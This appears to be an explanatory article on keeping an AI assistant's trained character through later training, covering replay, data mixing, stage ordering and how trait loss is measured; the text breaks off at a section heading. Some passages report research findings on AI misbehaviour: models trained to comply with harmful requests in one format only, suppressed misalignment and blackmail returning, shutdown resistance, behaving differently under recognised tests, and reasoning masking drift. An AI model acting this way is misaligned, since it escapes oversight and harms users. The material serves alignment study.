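# Replay, data mixing and stage ordering for keeping an assistant's character through post-training

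## What character training is and why later training can undo it

An AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT is a language model, a program that predicts text, that its developer has trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many developers also train the assistant to have a character, meaning stable traits, values and a manner that appear without a prompt asking for them. Traits such as candour, or a habit of encouraging users to reason for themselves, show across many situations. Training runs in stages that all change the same model, so a trait learned in one stage can fade during the next. To prevent this, developers can mix examples of the trait into later training, replay material from earlier stages, or reorder the stages.

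### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that each token (a word or piece of a word) becomes more probable given the tokens before it. In *Lecture 1* of a public course on post-training, Nathan Lambert says pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Midtraining uses the same next-token objective on a smaller, more carefully selected set of documents. The openly documented model Olmo 3 had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, followed by further training on long documents (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

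Everything after pretraining is post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes example answers more probable. It uses the same loss as pretraining but computes it only on the answer's tokens. Preference optimization favours whole answers that raters prefer, or that a reward model trained to imitate raters scores highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) maximizes the share of answers that a program accepts as correct, as in mathematics and coding.

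SFT, then DPO, then RLVR was the standard open recipe of 2024, and much of the research on retention assumes something like it. Frontier recipes have since changed. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe laboratories that train several specialist models, sometimes more than ten, and then train one general student to match the relevant specialist on each answer the student writes. Other laboratories still run reinforcement learning in successive stages. When a student learns from specialists, its manner in ordinary conversation presumably depends on which specialist supplies the targets for those conversations, as well as on which stage came last.

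### How developers train a character

Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, defines character training as the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality, its values and the manner of its answers. A prompt can do some of this for one conversation, but character training changes the weights and therefore the model's default behavior. Developers apply the usual post-training methods to data they have filtered or generated with the model's manner in mind.

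*Claude's Character* (2024) is one of the few public accounts of character training from a large developer. It describes a stage that Anthropic first added for Claude 3, using a variant of constitutional AI, in which a model's own judgments against written principles replace human ratings. Researchers write a list of traits in the first person. One trait is looking at things from many perspectives while remaining willing to disagree with views the assistant considers unethical, extreme or mistaken. Claude then writes user messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about values. It produces several answers to each message with the traits in view and ranks them by how well they fit. Anthropic trains a preference model on these rankings without human feedback, although researchers check closely how each trait changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic meant the traits as nudges rather than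 rules without exceptions, which makes them hard to test because a single answer that lacks a trait proves very little.

The post gives no data amounts and no measurements of how later training affected the traits. By January 2026, the written list had grown into a long prose constitution. Anthropic reported that it used the constitution at various stages of training and that Claude used it to generate many kinds of synthetic data.

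The available recipe with numbers comes from *Open Character Training*, by Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), who released their code, data and models. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one, a deliberately malicious one, and a candid one devoted to human flourishing. They trained each persona into three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

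The first stage is DPO towards a teacher. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its prompt and answers a set of user messages in character. The student answers the same messages with no such instructions. The teacher's answer becomes the preferred one, $y_w$, and the student's own answer the rejected one, $y_l$. For a message $x$, DPO then minimizes

$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

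where $\pi$ is the probability under the student in training, $\pi_{ref}$ the probability under the frozen student it started from, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $\beta$ (here 0.1) a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to these ratios. In words, the in-character answer has to gain probability relative to the student's old way of answering. The student no longer sees the constitution at any point, so it must produce the manner by default.

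The second stage is SFT on text that the student writes about itself. The student answers ten self-reflection prompts a thousand times each. For one of them, it writes a Wikipedia-style biography covering its character, beliefs and values. It also generates 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides. Training ends after one pass over these 12,000 transcripts. The transcripts add detail that the ten statements leave out. They are also on-model data, meaning text written by the model being trained.

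In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025), who co-authored the work with Maiya and colleagues, concludes that a personality is easy to imprint and that the hard part is getting data that match the intention. Their recipe does not address how to retain the personality through later training. Maiya and colleagues started from released assistants that had already been through post-training, and they did not train the finished personas any further. They tested persona strength by using prompts to put the character under pressure.

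Character training, however, need not come at the end. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) cite work that places it in pretraining, midtraining, SFT and reinforcement learning. They used synthetic documents, then SFT, then reinforcement learning with a judge that scored answers against a constitution. They also review conflicting findings from other work on whether character survives later reinforcement learning. Some trained dispositions persist nearly intact, while others are lost during ordinary capability training.

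### Why later training wears a trait away

The same weights in a neural network help produce both candid replies and working code, so training a model to code better can also change how candid it is. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) described this problem in image classifiers, where performance on an old task falls because the shared weights change without new guidance for that task.

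A little calculus shows what "no guidance" amounts to. Let $L_{new}$ be the loss of the later stage, and let $L_{old}$ be a loss that is low when the model shows the trait. In its simplest form, a training step moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ (the learning rate) against the gradient of $L_{new}$. Write $g_{new}$ and $g_{old}$ for the two gradients and $H$ for the curvature of $L_{old}$. The step then changes the old loss by about

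$$\Delta L_{old} \approx -\eta \, g_{old} \cdot g_{new} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \, g_{new}^{T} H g_{new}$$

The first term lowers the old loss if the new data favour the trait and raises it if they conflict with it. But after thorough character training, the weights lie close to a minimum of $L_{old}$, where $g_{old}$ is nearly zero and the curvature is not negative in any direction. The second term then dominates, and it can only raise the old loss or leave it unchanged. Even training that has nothing to do with candour will therefore generally reduce candour somewhat.

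The later stage also doesn't repair the damage. $L_{new}$ is an average over the new examples. If none of them depends on the trait, two settings of the weights that differ only in the trait have the same $L_{new}$, so the gradient doesn't push the model to recover the trait. When later training removes a trait without targeting it, this is called wash-out.

The order of training can make a network lose an old behaviour even when it has room for both the old and the new. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, using three tasks in a simulated 3D environment. On one task, networks earned an average reward of 29.2 when they trained on it alone and 32.4 when they trained on all three at once, so the network had room for all three skills. When networks trained on the tasks one after another, with the same total experience, the average dropped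 to 18.0.

Capacity does matter when a model has little left. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, with 6 million parameters, on 100 billion tokens, until it had almost no spare capacity. It could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same kind with capacity to spare improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, provided the training loss included the old material. They also found that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting, consistent with the $\eta^2$ in the second term, but requires proportionally more training steps.

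Language models show the same pattern with dispositions, and ordinary benchmarks can miss it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes two Qwen3-32B models that were trained for aligned behaviour, then trained further on harmless, unrelated data. Their scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, recovered while the misaligned behaviour that the earlier training had suppressed gradually returned towards its original level. A developer who watched only the GPQA score would have mistaken this for an improvement. The result comes from a single run per model.

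Later training can also directly oppose a trait rather than wash it out. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded character-trained models for breaking their own rules, and the models learned to do so. In this case, the first term of the equation is large and harmful at nearly every step. Putting trait examples back into such a stage makes two objectives compete, rather than filling a gap in the loss.

### The mixed loss and the three remedies

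If the trouble is a loss with no term for the trait, the obvious repair is to add one:

$$L = L_{new} + \lambda L_{old}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight training gives to keeping the old behaviour relative to learning the new task. At zero, the formula describes ordinary further training. A larger $\lambda$ preserves the old behaviour more firmly but, past some point, makes the new task slower or impossible to learn. Li and Hoiem used 1 for most of their experiments. Marek and colleagues used values up to 10 to minimise forgetting, and found that small, heavily trained models then failed to reach the target on the new task. In models with spare capacity, preserving the old behaviour interferes much less with learning the new task.

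Developers usually choose what share of the examples in a stage is old material rather than setting $\lambda$ directly. If that share is $p$ and every example counts equally, the average loss is $(1-p)L_{new} + pL_{old}$, which corresponds to $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. A 50 per cent share gives a $\lambda$ of 1, and a 5 per cent share gives about 0.05. But many training programs average over tokens instead. Suppose 10 per cent of the examples are trait conversations of 300 tokens and the rest are worked mathematical solutions of 3,000. The trait conversations then make up about 1 per cent of the tokens, and $\lambda$ is close to 0.01. Anyone who reports or copies a mixing ratio should say whether it counts examples or tokens.

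The simplest form of $L_{old}$ trains the model to reproduce the text of old examples. Another trains it to keep the probabilities it gave each token before the new stage began, which carries more information per example. Li and Hoiem had no old data, so they recorded the original network's outputs on the new images and trained the network to preserve them. The penalty in RLHF is similar to their method. It keeps the model near a reference copy, but only on the current stage's prompts. If those prompts are all mathematics, the penalty doesn't measure how the model talks to someone who is upset.

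Three remedies follow from this. Data mixing puts examples with different purposes into one training stage, such as conversations that show a trait alongside coding problems. Replay is data mixing in which the added examples come from an earlier stage or imitate its data. They may be the original examples or new ones the model generates. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that uses both, which was possible because the base model's post-training data were public. Stage ordering changes the sequence of the stages but not their content. Character training may go early, in the hope that the model absorbs it before anything else, or last, so that no later training weakens it.

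The word "replay" refers to two practices. Trait replay adds trait examples to a later stage, such as SFT on code, to keep the trait. General replay adds ordinary examples, such as mathematics, code and everyday chat, to the character stage to keep capability. Both use the same formula. In trait replay during SFT on code, $L_{new}$ covers the code and $L_{old}$ covers the trait, while in general replay the trait moves to $L_{new}$ and the ordinary examples make up $L_{old}$. Khursheed and colleagues used general replay when they mixed mathematics and programming problems into their character SFT. Good benchmark scores after such a mixture don't show whether the character will survive the next stage.

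Replay is much older than chat assistants. It comes from continual learning, the study of systems that learn tasks one after another and must be stable enough to keep old skills and plastic enough to gain new ones. Rolnick and colleagues used replay against forgetting in reinforcement learning. They trained on an even mix of new and stored experience and added a loss term that penalised the network for departing from its past behaviour, which nearly eliminated forgetting in their tasks.

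### Refusal as a stand-in for character

Most experiments on retention in language models measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, and the more careful studies add the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The methods have also been developed around safety. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) lists safety demonstrations mixed into fine-tuning data, replay of synthetic safety examples, and several defences against harmful fine-tuning. According to *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers have paid less attention to how well the classical remedies for forgetting preserve safety than to how well they preserve performance on earlier tasks. Aspects of character beyond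 safety have received even less attention.

Refusal is a popular measure because it is easy to score, and it is a real disposition that developers want to keep, but it has serious gaps as a proxy for character. Maiya and colleagues asked several of their persona models, "Where can I buy steroids?" The sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic models each declined in their own way, and the original Llama declined in one flat line. All six responses would count the same toward an attack success rate, so a model could lose its whole personality in later training without changing that rate.

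Fine-tuning can also shift one disposition without detectably shifting another. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on correct, harmless medical advice. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B's, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, fell by 31 points. Neither model showed a detectable loss on a second disposition, the tendency to decline resources or influence beyond what a task needs. These comparisons were exploratory and the refusal test had only 35 questions, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. The study could also have missed a loss of several points on the second disposition for Llama. Still, the gap is wide enough to make refusal a poor measure of other dispositions.

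Later training data also affect manner more often than refusal. Harmful requests are rare in coding or mathematics examples, so those examples mostly don't train refusal either way, but every example answer has a manner. A thousand tutoring answers that hand over the solution train the model against encouraging students to reason for themselves, whatever subject the developer meant to teach. Lambert hypothesizes in *Lecture 13* that all data work on a very good model eventually becomes a kind of character training. If that is right, later stages may steadily train against curiosity or respect for a user's own reasoning while merely failing to reinforce refusal, and the amount of replay that protects refusal may be too small to protect those traits.

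A trait that runs through whole replies might also be harder to remove than refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* cites earlier work that attributes the fragility of safety training to its concentration in the first few tokens of an answer, where later fine-tuning can easily change the outcome. Results on refusal therefore don't set an upper or lower bound on how much of a character trait later training will remove, and a developer who cares about another trait has to measure that trait.

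## Measuring how much of a trait survives

To find out whether a trait survived, a developer has to measure it before character training, immediately afterward, and again after each later stage. A score for the finished model alone doesn't show where a problem arose. Suppose the finished model encourages users to reason for themselves in half of its tutoring answers. Character training may never have produced a higher rate, or it may have produced a much higher one that a later stage reduced, and the two problems need different fixes. The tests have to stay the same throughout, so it helps to choose them before character training begins and to keep a copy of the model from every stage.

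### The share of the trait lost

Call the three scores base, installed and after. "Base" here means the model just before character training, which may already be a working assistant. The share of the installed trait that later training removed is

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{installed}}{\text{base} - \text{installed}}$$

In an invented example, a model shows the trait in 20 per cent of answers before character training, in 80 per cent after it, and in 50 per cent after SFT on code. The share of the gain lost is (50 − 80) / (20 − 80), or one half. A value of 0 means the trait is intact, and 1 means the model shows it only as often as before character training. A negative value means the later stage strengthened the trait.

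The formula also works for scores where lower is better. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy) scored its two aligned Qwen3-32B models by how often they harmed people or leaked data in simulated workplace scenarios. One of them lost up to 88 per cent of its gains from alignment training during harmless later training.

The ratio becomes useless when the installed gap is small. If each score has an independent standard error $\sigma$, the gap is $G$ and the true share lost is $R$, then the standard error of the ratio is about

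$$\frac{\sigma}{|G|}\sqrt{1 + (1-R)^2 + R^2}$$

If each score has an error of 3 points and half the trait is lost, the error in the estimated fraction that survives is 6 percentage points when the gap between the original trained score and the baseline is 60 points. When the gap is only 6 points, the error is 61 percentage points, which makes the estimate too uncertain to be useful. It is then better to report the three raw scores without the ratio.

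The formula can also hide a large rise in failures when scores are near the top of the scale. With a base score of 20 per cent, an installed score of 98 and a later score of 90, it gives a loss of 10 per cent, even though answers without the trait have become five times as common. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by converting scores to logits, $\log(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is the score as a fraction. On the logit scale, the loss here is 32 per cent. Both figures are valid, but the second is more useful to a developer who cares about rare failures.

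The formula also assumes that the later stage would not have changed the trait in the base model, which is often false. Hunter and colleagues trained models on small datasets meant to teach no trait in particular, and traits in Qwen3.5-9B still moved about half as far as they typically did when training targeted some other trait. Averaged over the runs that targeted other traits, the model's traits shifted back towards the pretrained model it came from, with a correlation of 0.88 across 24 traits. Running the same later stage on a copy that never had character training controls for these shifts. If SFT on code moves that copy from 20 to 35 per cent in the invented example, character training now accounts for 15 points of difference, down from 60, so it has lost three quarters of its effect rather than the half given by the formula.

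### Tests for a trait

Maiya and colleagues built a test of revealed preferences that doesn't require guessing in advance which traits will change. They listed about 150 one-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". In a system prompt, they gave the model two of these traits and instructed it to adopt one without saying which it had chosen. The model then answered an ordinary user message, and a second model judged which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 choices, they computed an Elo rating for each trait, the same kind of rating used for chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one that the higher-rated trait is chosen.

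The test detects broad shifts, including unrequested ones. The constitutions described only desired behaviour, but ratings for opposing traits such as arrogance also fell. However, Elo ratings are relative, so a trait can lose points because the model has come to prefer another one. A model that chooses a trait when offered two may also not show that trait unprompted.

A persona classifier can measure a trait from ordinary answers. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small text model, to identify which of their eleven personas had written a given answer. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its predictions for a persona that are right with the share of that persona's answers that it finds. Macro-F1 averages this over the personas with equal weight, and random guessing among the eleven gives about 0.09. The classifier takes little compute to run and is sensitive to manner,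 but it can only assign answers to the eleven personas, none of which is the plain assistant. To track wash-out, the base model's answers could be added as a twelfth class, so that the classifier can label a faded persona correctly.

Prompts that ask a model to break character test how firmly it holds a trait. Maiya and colleagues appended instructions to 500 user prompts, in eight different wordings, telling the model to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often reverted to the generic assistant, while models trained on one mostly kept it. In another version of the test, the original model wrote the first answer, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The classifier scored 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma, compared with 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 for models that had been through only the DPO stage.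 Since these tests separate shallow traits from deeper ones, they may reveal erosion before ordinary prompts do.

Researchers usually test for values, as opposed to manner, with open-ended questions whose answers the value should affect. De la Fuente and Conmy tested concern for animals with 200 prompts that asked for practical advice, fiction, code and facts, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 5. Some prompts challenged the trait, for instance by claiming that shrimp feel no pain. The coding questions tested whether the trait stayed out of answers where it was irrelevant. A model's description of its own values is weaker evidence. Maiya and colleagues cite work in which self-reports correlated only weakly with how people perceived the assistant, and Kaplan points out that the model produces the description with the same weights whose change is in question.

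Multi-turn audits are used to find failures that appear only after several turns. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, a researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation. An auditor model plans a scenario and plays it out with the target model, simulating tools where needed, and a judge model scores the transcript on several dimensions. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's equivalent into 197, then uses Petri to generate adversarial conversations that test them. It also searches over single prompts, because the long audits miss some failures that a single prompt can trigger.

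Audits need more resources per data point than the other tests, so samples tend to be small. De la Fuente and Conmy used 36 scenarios of up to eight turns, scored from 1 to 10 for resistance to shutdown. Three audits of one unchanged model gave average scores with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a difference of that size between two checkpoints is weak evidence of a real change.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) makes its test scenarios more realistic. In Kaplan's study, judges rated the questions about 6 out of 7 for looking like a test. The most test-like questions on self-interest showed the same amount of drift as the others, which is mildly reassuring.

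### The same model outside chat

A persona that is easy to detect in chat can be hard to detect elsewhere. In a replication with ten of the eleven personas, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 on chat answers, close to the 0.86 to 0.95 that Maiya and colleagues reported. When the same models carried out tasks with simulated tools, each ending in an email, the classifier scored only 0.29 to 0.55 on the email text, depending on the model. Those scores are still far above chance, and above the 0.18 to 0.26 for models that had only the DPO stage.

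Part of the drop may come from the classifier, which learned from chat answers and not from emails. The models may also tone down their character in any email, with or without tools, but the experiment couldn't check this because it included no emails written in ordinary chat. Either way, a developer whose product works as an agent needs separate base, installed and later scores for agent tasks, rather than relying on the chat score. Chat answers also failed to reveal a change in the behavior of models trained to act as trade dispatchers.

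Step-by-step reasoning can also mask a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model with reasoning on declined unneeded resources and influence about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model declined them 30 percentage points less often. In a follow-up, letting the model reason for just 256 tokens hid about four fifths of the shift.

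The gap may not be the same size in character training. Kaplan trained a bad disposition in, whereas wash-out removes a good one, and the lack of reasoning in Kaplan's training examples may explain part of the gap. But the gap is large enough to justify running every trait test with and without reasoning if users can switch reasoning off.

### Side effects on other values

Testing only the target trait will miss what character training does to the rest of the character. *EigenBench* (2025) introduced a way to score models against any written constitution by having them judge one another. Two models answer the same dilemma without seeing the constitution, and a third, which isn't told which model wrote which answer, picks the one that fits the constitution better. Many such judgments yield a matrix $T$, in which $T_{ij}$ is the trust that judge $i$ places in model $j$. The final scores $t$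 solve $t = tT$, so judgments from higher-scoring models carry more weight. After conversion to Elo, a 400-point gap corresponds to a tenfold difference in score.

*Side Effects of Character Training* applies this method to eleven versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each trained on one of the constitutions from Maiya and colleagues, and scores every version on all eleven constitutions. Training on a constitution raised the score on that constitution by 156 Elo points on average, or about 2.5 times the original score. The sycophancy score rose most, by 241 points.

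The smallest gain, 15 points, was on goodness, the constitution about candour and human flourishing. Training on any of the other ten, including the loving one, lowered goodness. This is probably because Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless, so its goodness score could fall much further than it could rise. The loss formula also fails for traits like goodness. If a later stage lowered the score by 60 points, the formula would give a loss of 400 per cent of the trait.

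In the oddest result, the model trained to be sarcastic scored 140 points above the original on the misalignment constitution, which describes hidden malice, while the model trained on that constitution gained only 115. Prompting for sarcasm did not have this effect. The judges treated prompted sarcasm as a performance but read trained sarcasm as closer to the quiet harm the constitution describes.

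These figures come from one small model and one set of dilemmas about AI risk. Weighting the judges is also doubtful for misalignment, because there is no obvious reason to think a malicious model is a better judge of malice. But Hunter and colleagues found similar surprises with a different method. When they trained three models to be more cooperative, all three complied more with harmful requests. Across their successful runs, untargeted traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one.

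Side effects also change during training. During the loving version of Qwen's DPO stage, most of the gain in lovingness came early, while goodness fell. Saving and scoring a few intermediate checkpoints may therefore reveal one with most of the trait and weaker side effects.

### Costs to record alongside the trait

Refusal should be measured by both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate (the share of harmless requests the model refuses), because a model can get a perfect zero on the first by refusing everything and on the second by refusing nothing. The harmless requests should include questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, since needless refusals tend to occur on those.

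Both rates depend on how unfinished answers are counted. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests, refuses 50 and runs out of tokens on 30. Its attack success rate is 20 per cent of all requests but 29 per cent of those it finished answering. In Kaplan's study, the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B almost never ran out of tokens while reasoning, but after fine-tuning on correct medical advice it did so at least once on 30 per cent of the questions. Kaplan reports unfinished answers separately, which is the safest policy.

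Unfinished answers distort capability scores as well. De la Fuente and Conmy trained every weight of Qwen3-32B on trait data written by another model, and its score on the science test GPQA fell from about 70 per cent to 50.5 per cent. The trained model gave a final answer to only 71 per cent of the questions, against 98 per cent for the original, but this explains only part of the drop, because the original also did better on the questions the trained model finished. Accuracy on finished answers alone hides that difference. The trained model got about 71 per cent of its finished answers right, close to the original's overall score, but it had left the harder questions unfinished. A fair report therefore gives accuracy over all questions, the share finished, accuracy on the finished ones, and the original model's accuracy on those same questions.

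Some benchmarks cannot detect this failure. Maiya and colleagues measured capability by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answer options, so the model never has to write an answer. They concluded that character training had little effect on capability, apart from the malicious persona, but their figures are more mixed. For the Qwen persona devoted to human flourishing, the score on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) fell from 54.7 to 47.9, while the score on WinoGrande (common sense) rose from 59.5 to 70.2. An average over benchmarks would have hidden both changes.

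### Errors in the measurement itself

Two models' scores may differ only because the models were tested on different days. In one of de la Fuente and Conmy's comparisons, the misbehaviour rates of two models appeared to differ by 8.3 percentage points, but the difference shrank to 0.2 points when they ran both models in the same session. The larger gap would have been enough to prefer one training recipe over another. They now test models in the same session where they can. Otherwise, they include the base model in every batch and combine batches only if the base model's score has not changed.

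They also found that an earlier grader, GPT-4.1, had counted about twice as many lethal actions as there were, and that the excess varied from model to model. The variation matters more than the doubling, because a constant factor cancels out when the loss is calculated as a ratio. Suppose the true misbehaviour rate is 40 per cent in the base model, 5 per cent once the trait is installed and 15 per cent after later training. Later training has then undone 10 of the 35 points gained, a loss of 29 per cent. Doubling all three rates leaves that figure unchanged, but doubling only the last raises it to 71 per cent. It is therefore worth checking a grader against human labels on answers from every checkpoint, not just one.

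Using a second judge is an easier way to check the scores. Hunter and colleagues had another model rescore 1,200 answers, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92 overall but at only 0.69 for the trait with the lowest correlation.

Sampling noise remains even with a perfect grader. Kaplan measures it with a null test, asking the same model the same questions twice. The two scores typically differed by about 3 points. With 30 questions in six paraphrases each, the smallest drift the test would detect four times in five was between 3 and 11 points, depending on the model and the trait. With 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a test of that size could easily miss a 10-point rise in the attack success rate.

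The judge contributed at most 16 per cent of the variability, so adding questions helps more than improving the judge. Halving the smallest detectable drift still takes four times as many questions. Paraphrases don't count as new questions, because answers to them tend to agree. A result of "no change" should include the largest change the test could have missed.

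## Finding which later stage wears a trait away

Suppose a model shows a trait in 80 per cent of its answers after character training and in 45 per cent after all training ends. The right remedy depends on what the later stages taught. If their data had no bearing on the trait, it faded from neglect because nothing in the loss preserved it, and trait replay can supply the missing training signal. If the later data or rewards favoured the opposite behaviour, the cause is contradiction. Trait examples added to such a stage have to outweigh the opposing ones, and it is usually easier to find the opposing ones and change them.

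Training data can contradict a trait without anyone intending it. For example, tutoring answers that give the solution contradict a habit of letting users reason for themselves. Data in which a model calls software tools with no user present mostly leaves that habit unused.

### What opposing examples teach

In the simplest case of contradiction, all the prompts are of one kind and every answer shows either the trait or its opposite. Let 500 training examples show the trait and 100 show the opposite, and let $q$ be the probability that the model shows the trait. The cross-entropy loss, which SFT minimizes, is then

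$$L(q) = -500 \log q - 100 \log(1-q)$$

The slope of the loss, $-500/q + 100/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 500/600$, so a fully trained model shows the trait about 83 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent would take 1,900 trait examples against the same 100 opposing ones, and 99 per cent would take 9,900. Rewriting the 100 opposing examples would remove the conflict.

This assumes that both kinds of example appear in the same stage. If the 500 examples are used in character training and only the 100 are used in a later stage, the later stage's loss is $-100\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0$. How much of the trait survives then depends on how early that stage stops.

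The same proportions have a more extreme effect in DPO and reinforcement learning than in SFT. With 500 DPO pairs that prefer the trait and 100 that prefer its opposite, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 5/6$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the log odds of the trait since the stage began. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, that multiplies the odds by $5^{10}$, or almost ten million. If reinforcement learning rewards the trait five times in six and its opposite otherwise, a model that shows the trait with probability $q$ has an expected reward of $\tfrac{5}{6}q + \tfrac{1}{6}(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. Real runs stop well short of these limits, but a five-to-one majority against a trait still pushes it towards zero under both methods, whereas SFT leaves it at 17 per cent.

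Real models also depart from the 83 per cent because their prompts vary, so they can learn the trait for one kind of prompt and its opposite for another. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the open model gpt-oss-20b for complying with harmful requests in one format and penalised it for complying with the same requests in plain form. Within 60 steps, its rate of seriously harmful answers in that format rose from 8 to 82 per cent, but the rate on plain requests barely changed, so a trait test that used only plain prompts would have missed the rise.

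A developer estimating the balance of examples for and against a trait should count only those that distinguish the trait from its opposite. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), making 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contradict a motivation learned in midtraining cut the share of choices that followed it from 90 to 13 per cent. The other 98 per cent of examples fitted both that motivation and the competing one, so they did not offset the 2 per cent.

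Traits respond differently to the same mixture. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes training the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, with some answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest from Olmo 3's training data. One Gemini quirk, doubting that the year is 2026, grew smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. Another, resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, seemed to need fewer Gemini answers and varied more from run to run. A reasonable first guess is that a trait grows in proportion to the share of answers from the model that has it, but this needs checking at two or three mixing ratios for each trait.

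### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization

SFT can change a model's values quickly, even when nobody chose the data with values in mind. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from pretraining through SFT and preference optimization. At each checkpoint, they asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the issue, opposed it or was neutral. On a sample of 100 answers, its classifications matched the researchers' 92 per cent of the time.

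They compared two popular SFT datasets: WildChat, which consists of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Alpaca, which consists of machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9 per cent of training steps. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive answer by 15. The datasets lean the same way. On the tested topics, 72 per cent of WildChat's examples were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive.

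Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but the data can also affect character. WildChat's neutral answers, for example, conflict with the earlier training of a model taught to state its views candidly. The experiment started from pretrained models, so it shows how fast SFT installs values, not how fast it overwrites an established character.

Preference optimization usually changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues continued training on two standard preference datasets, using DPO, PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF) and SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference copy of the model). They describe the resulting drift as minimal, which fits many of their results. But in one comparison SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points and PPO by 20, shifts that would matter to a developer trying to preserve a trait.

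They attribute the generally small drift to the data. In standard preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers differ mostly in length, tone and wording, and seldom in position. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on the supportive answers raised support on immigration by 53 points under DPO, 15 under SimPO and 0 under PPO. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, because the model rarely gave opposing answers to begin with.

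A developer can therefore predict much of a preference stage's effect by scoring the chosen and rejected answers for the trait before training. If the two sets score about the same, the stage does not reinforce the trait. If the rejected answers show it more often, the stage trains against it. Optimizing for something else does not always weaken a trait. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety training persisted through later DPO on helpfulness, although the researchers had predicted a dramatic loss.

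The best evidence from a large production model also points to SFT. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which went through SFT and the later stages, with versions trained only on the Gemini SFT data after pretraining. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, over-refusal and cheating on a programming task, along with 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly on all of them.

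For these two models, the later stages neither added nor removed much of what the tests measured, so the SFT data is a good place to start looking for a lost disposition. The team does not extend the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. Readers of the Google DeepMind post objected that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. They also suggested that Gemini's safety reinforcement learning may be weak, in which case a laboratory with stronger reinforcement learning could see much larger changes. The tests also concentrate on safety, so they could have missed a change in warmth or curiosity.

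### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

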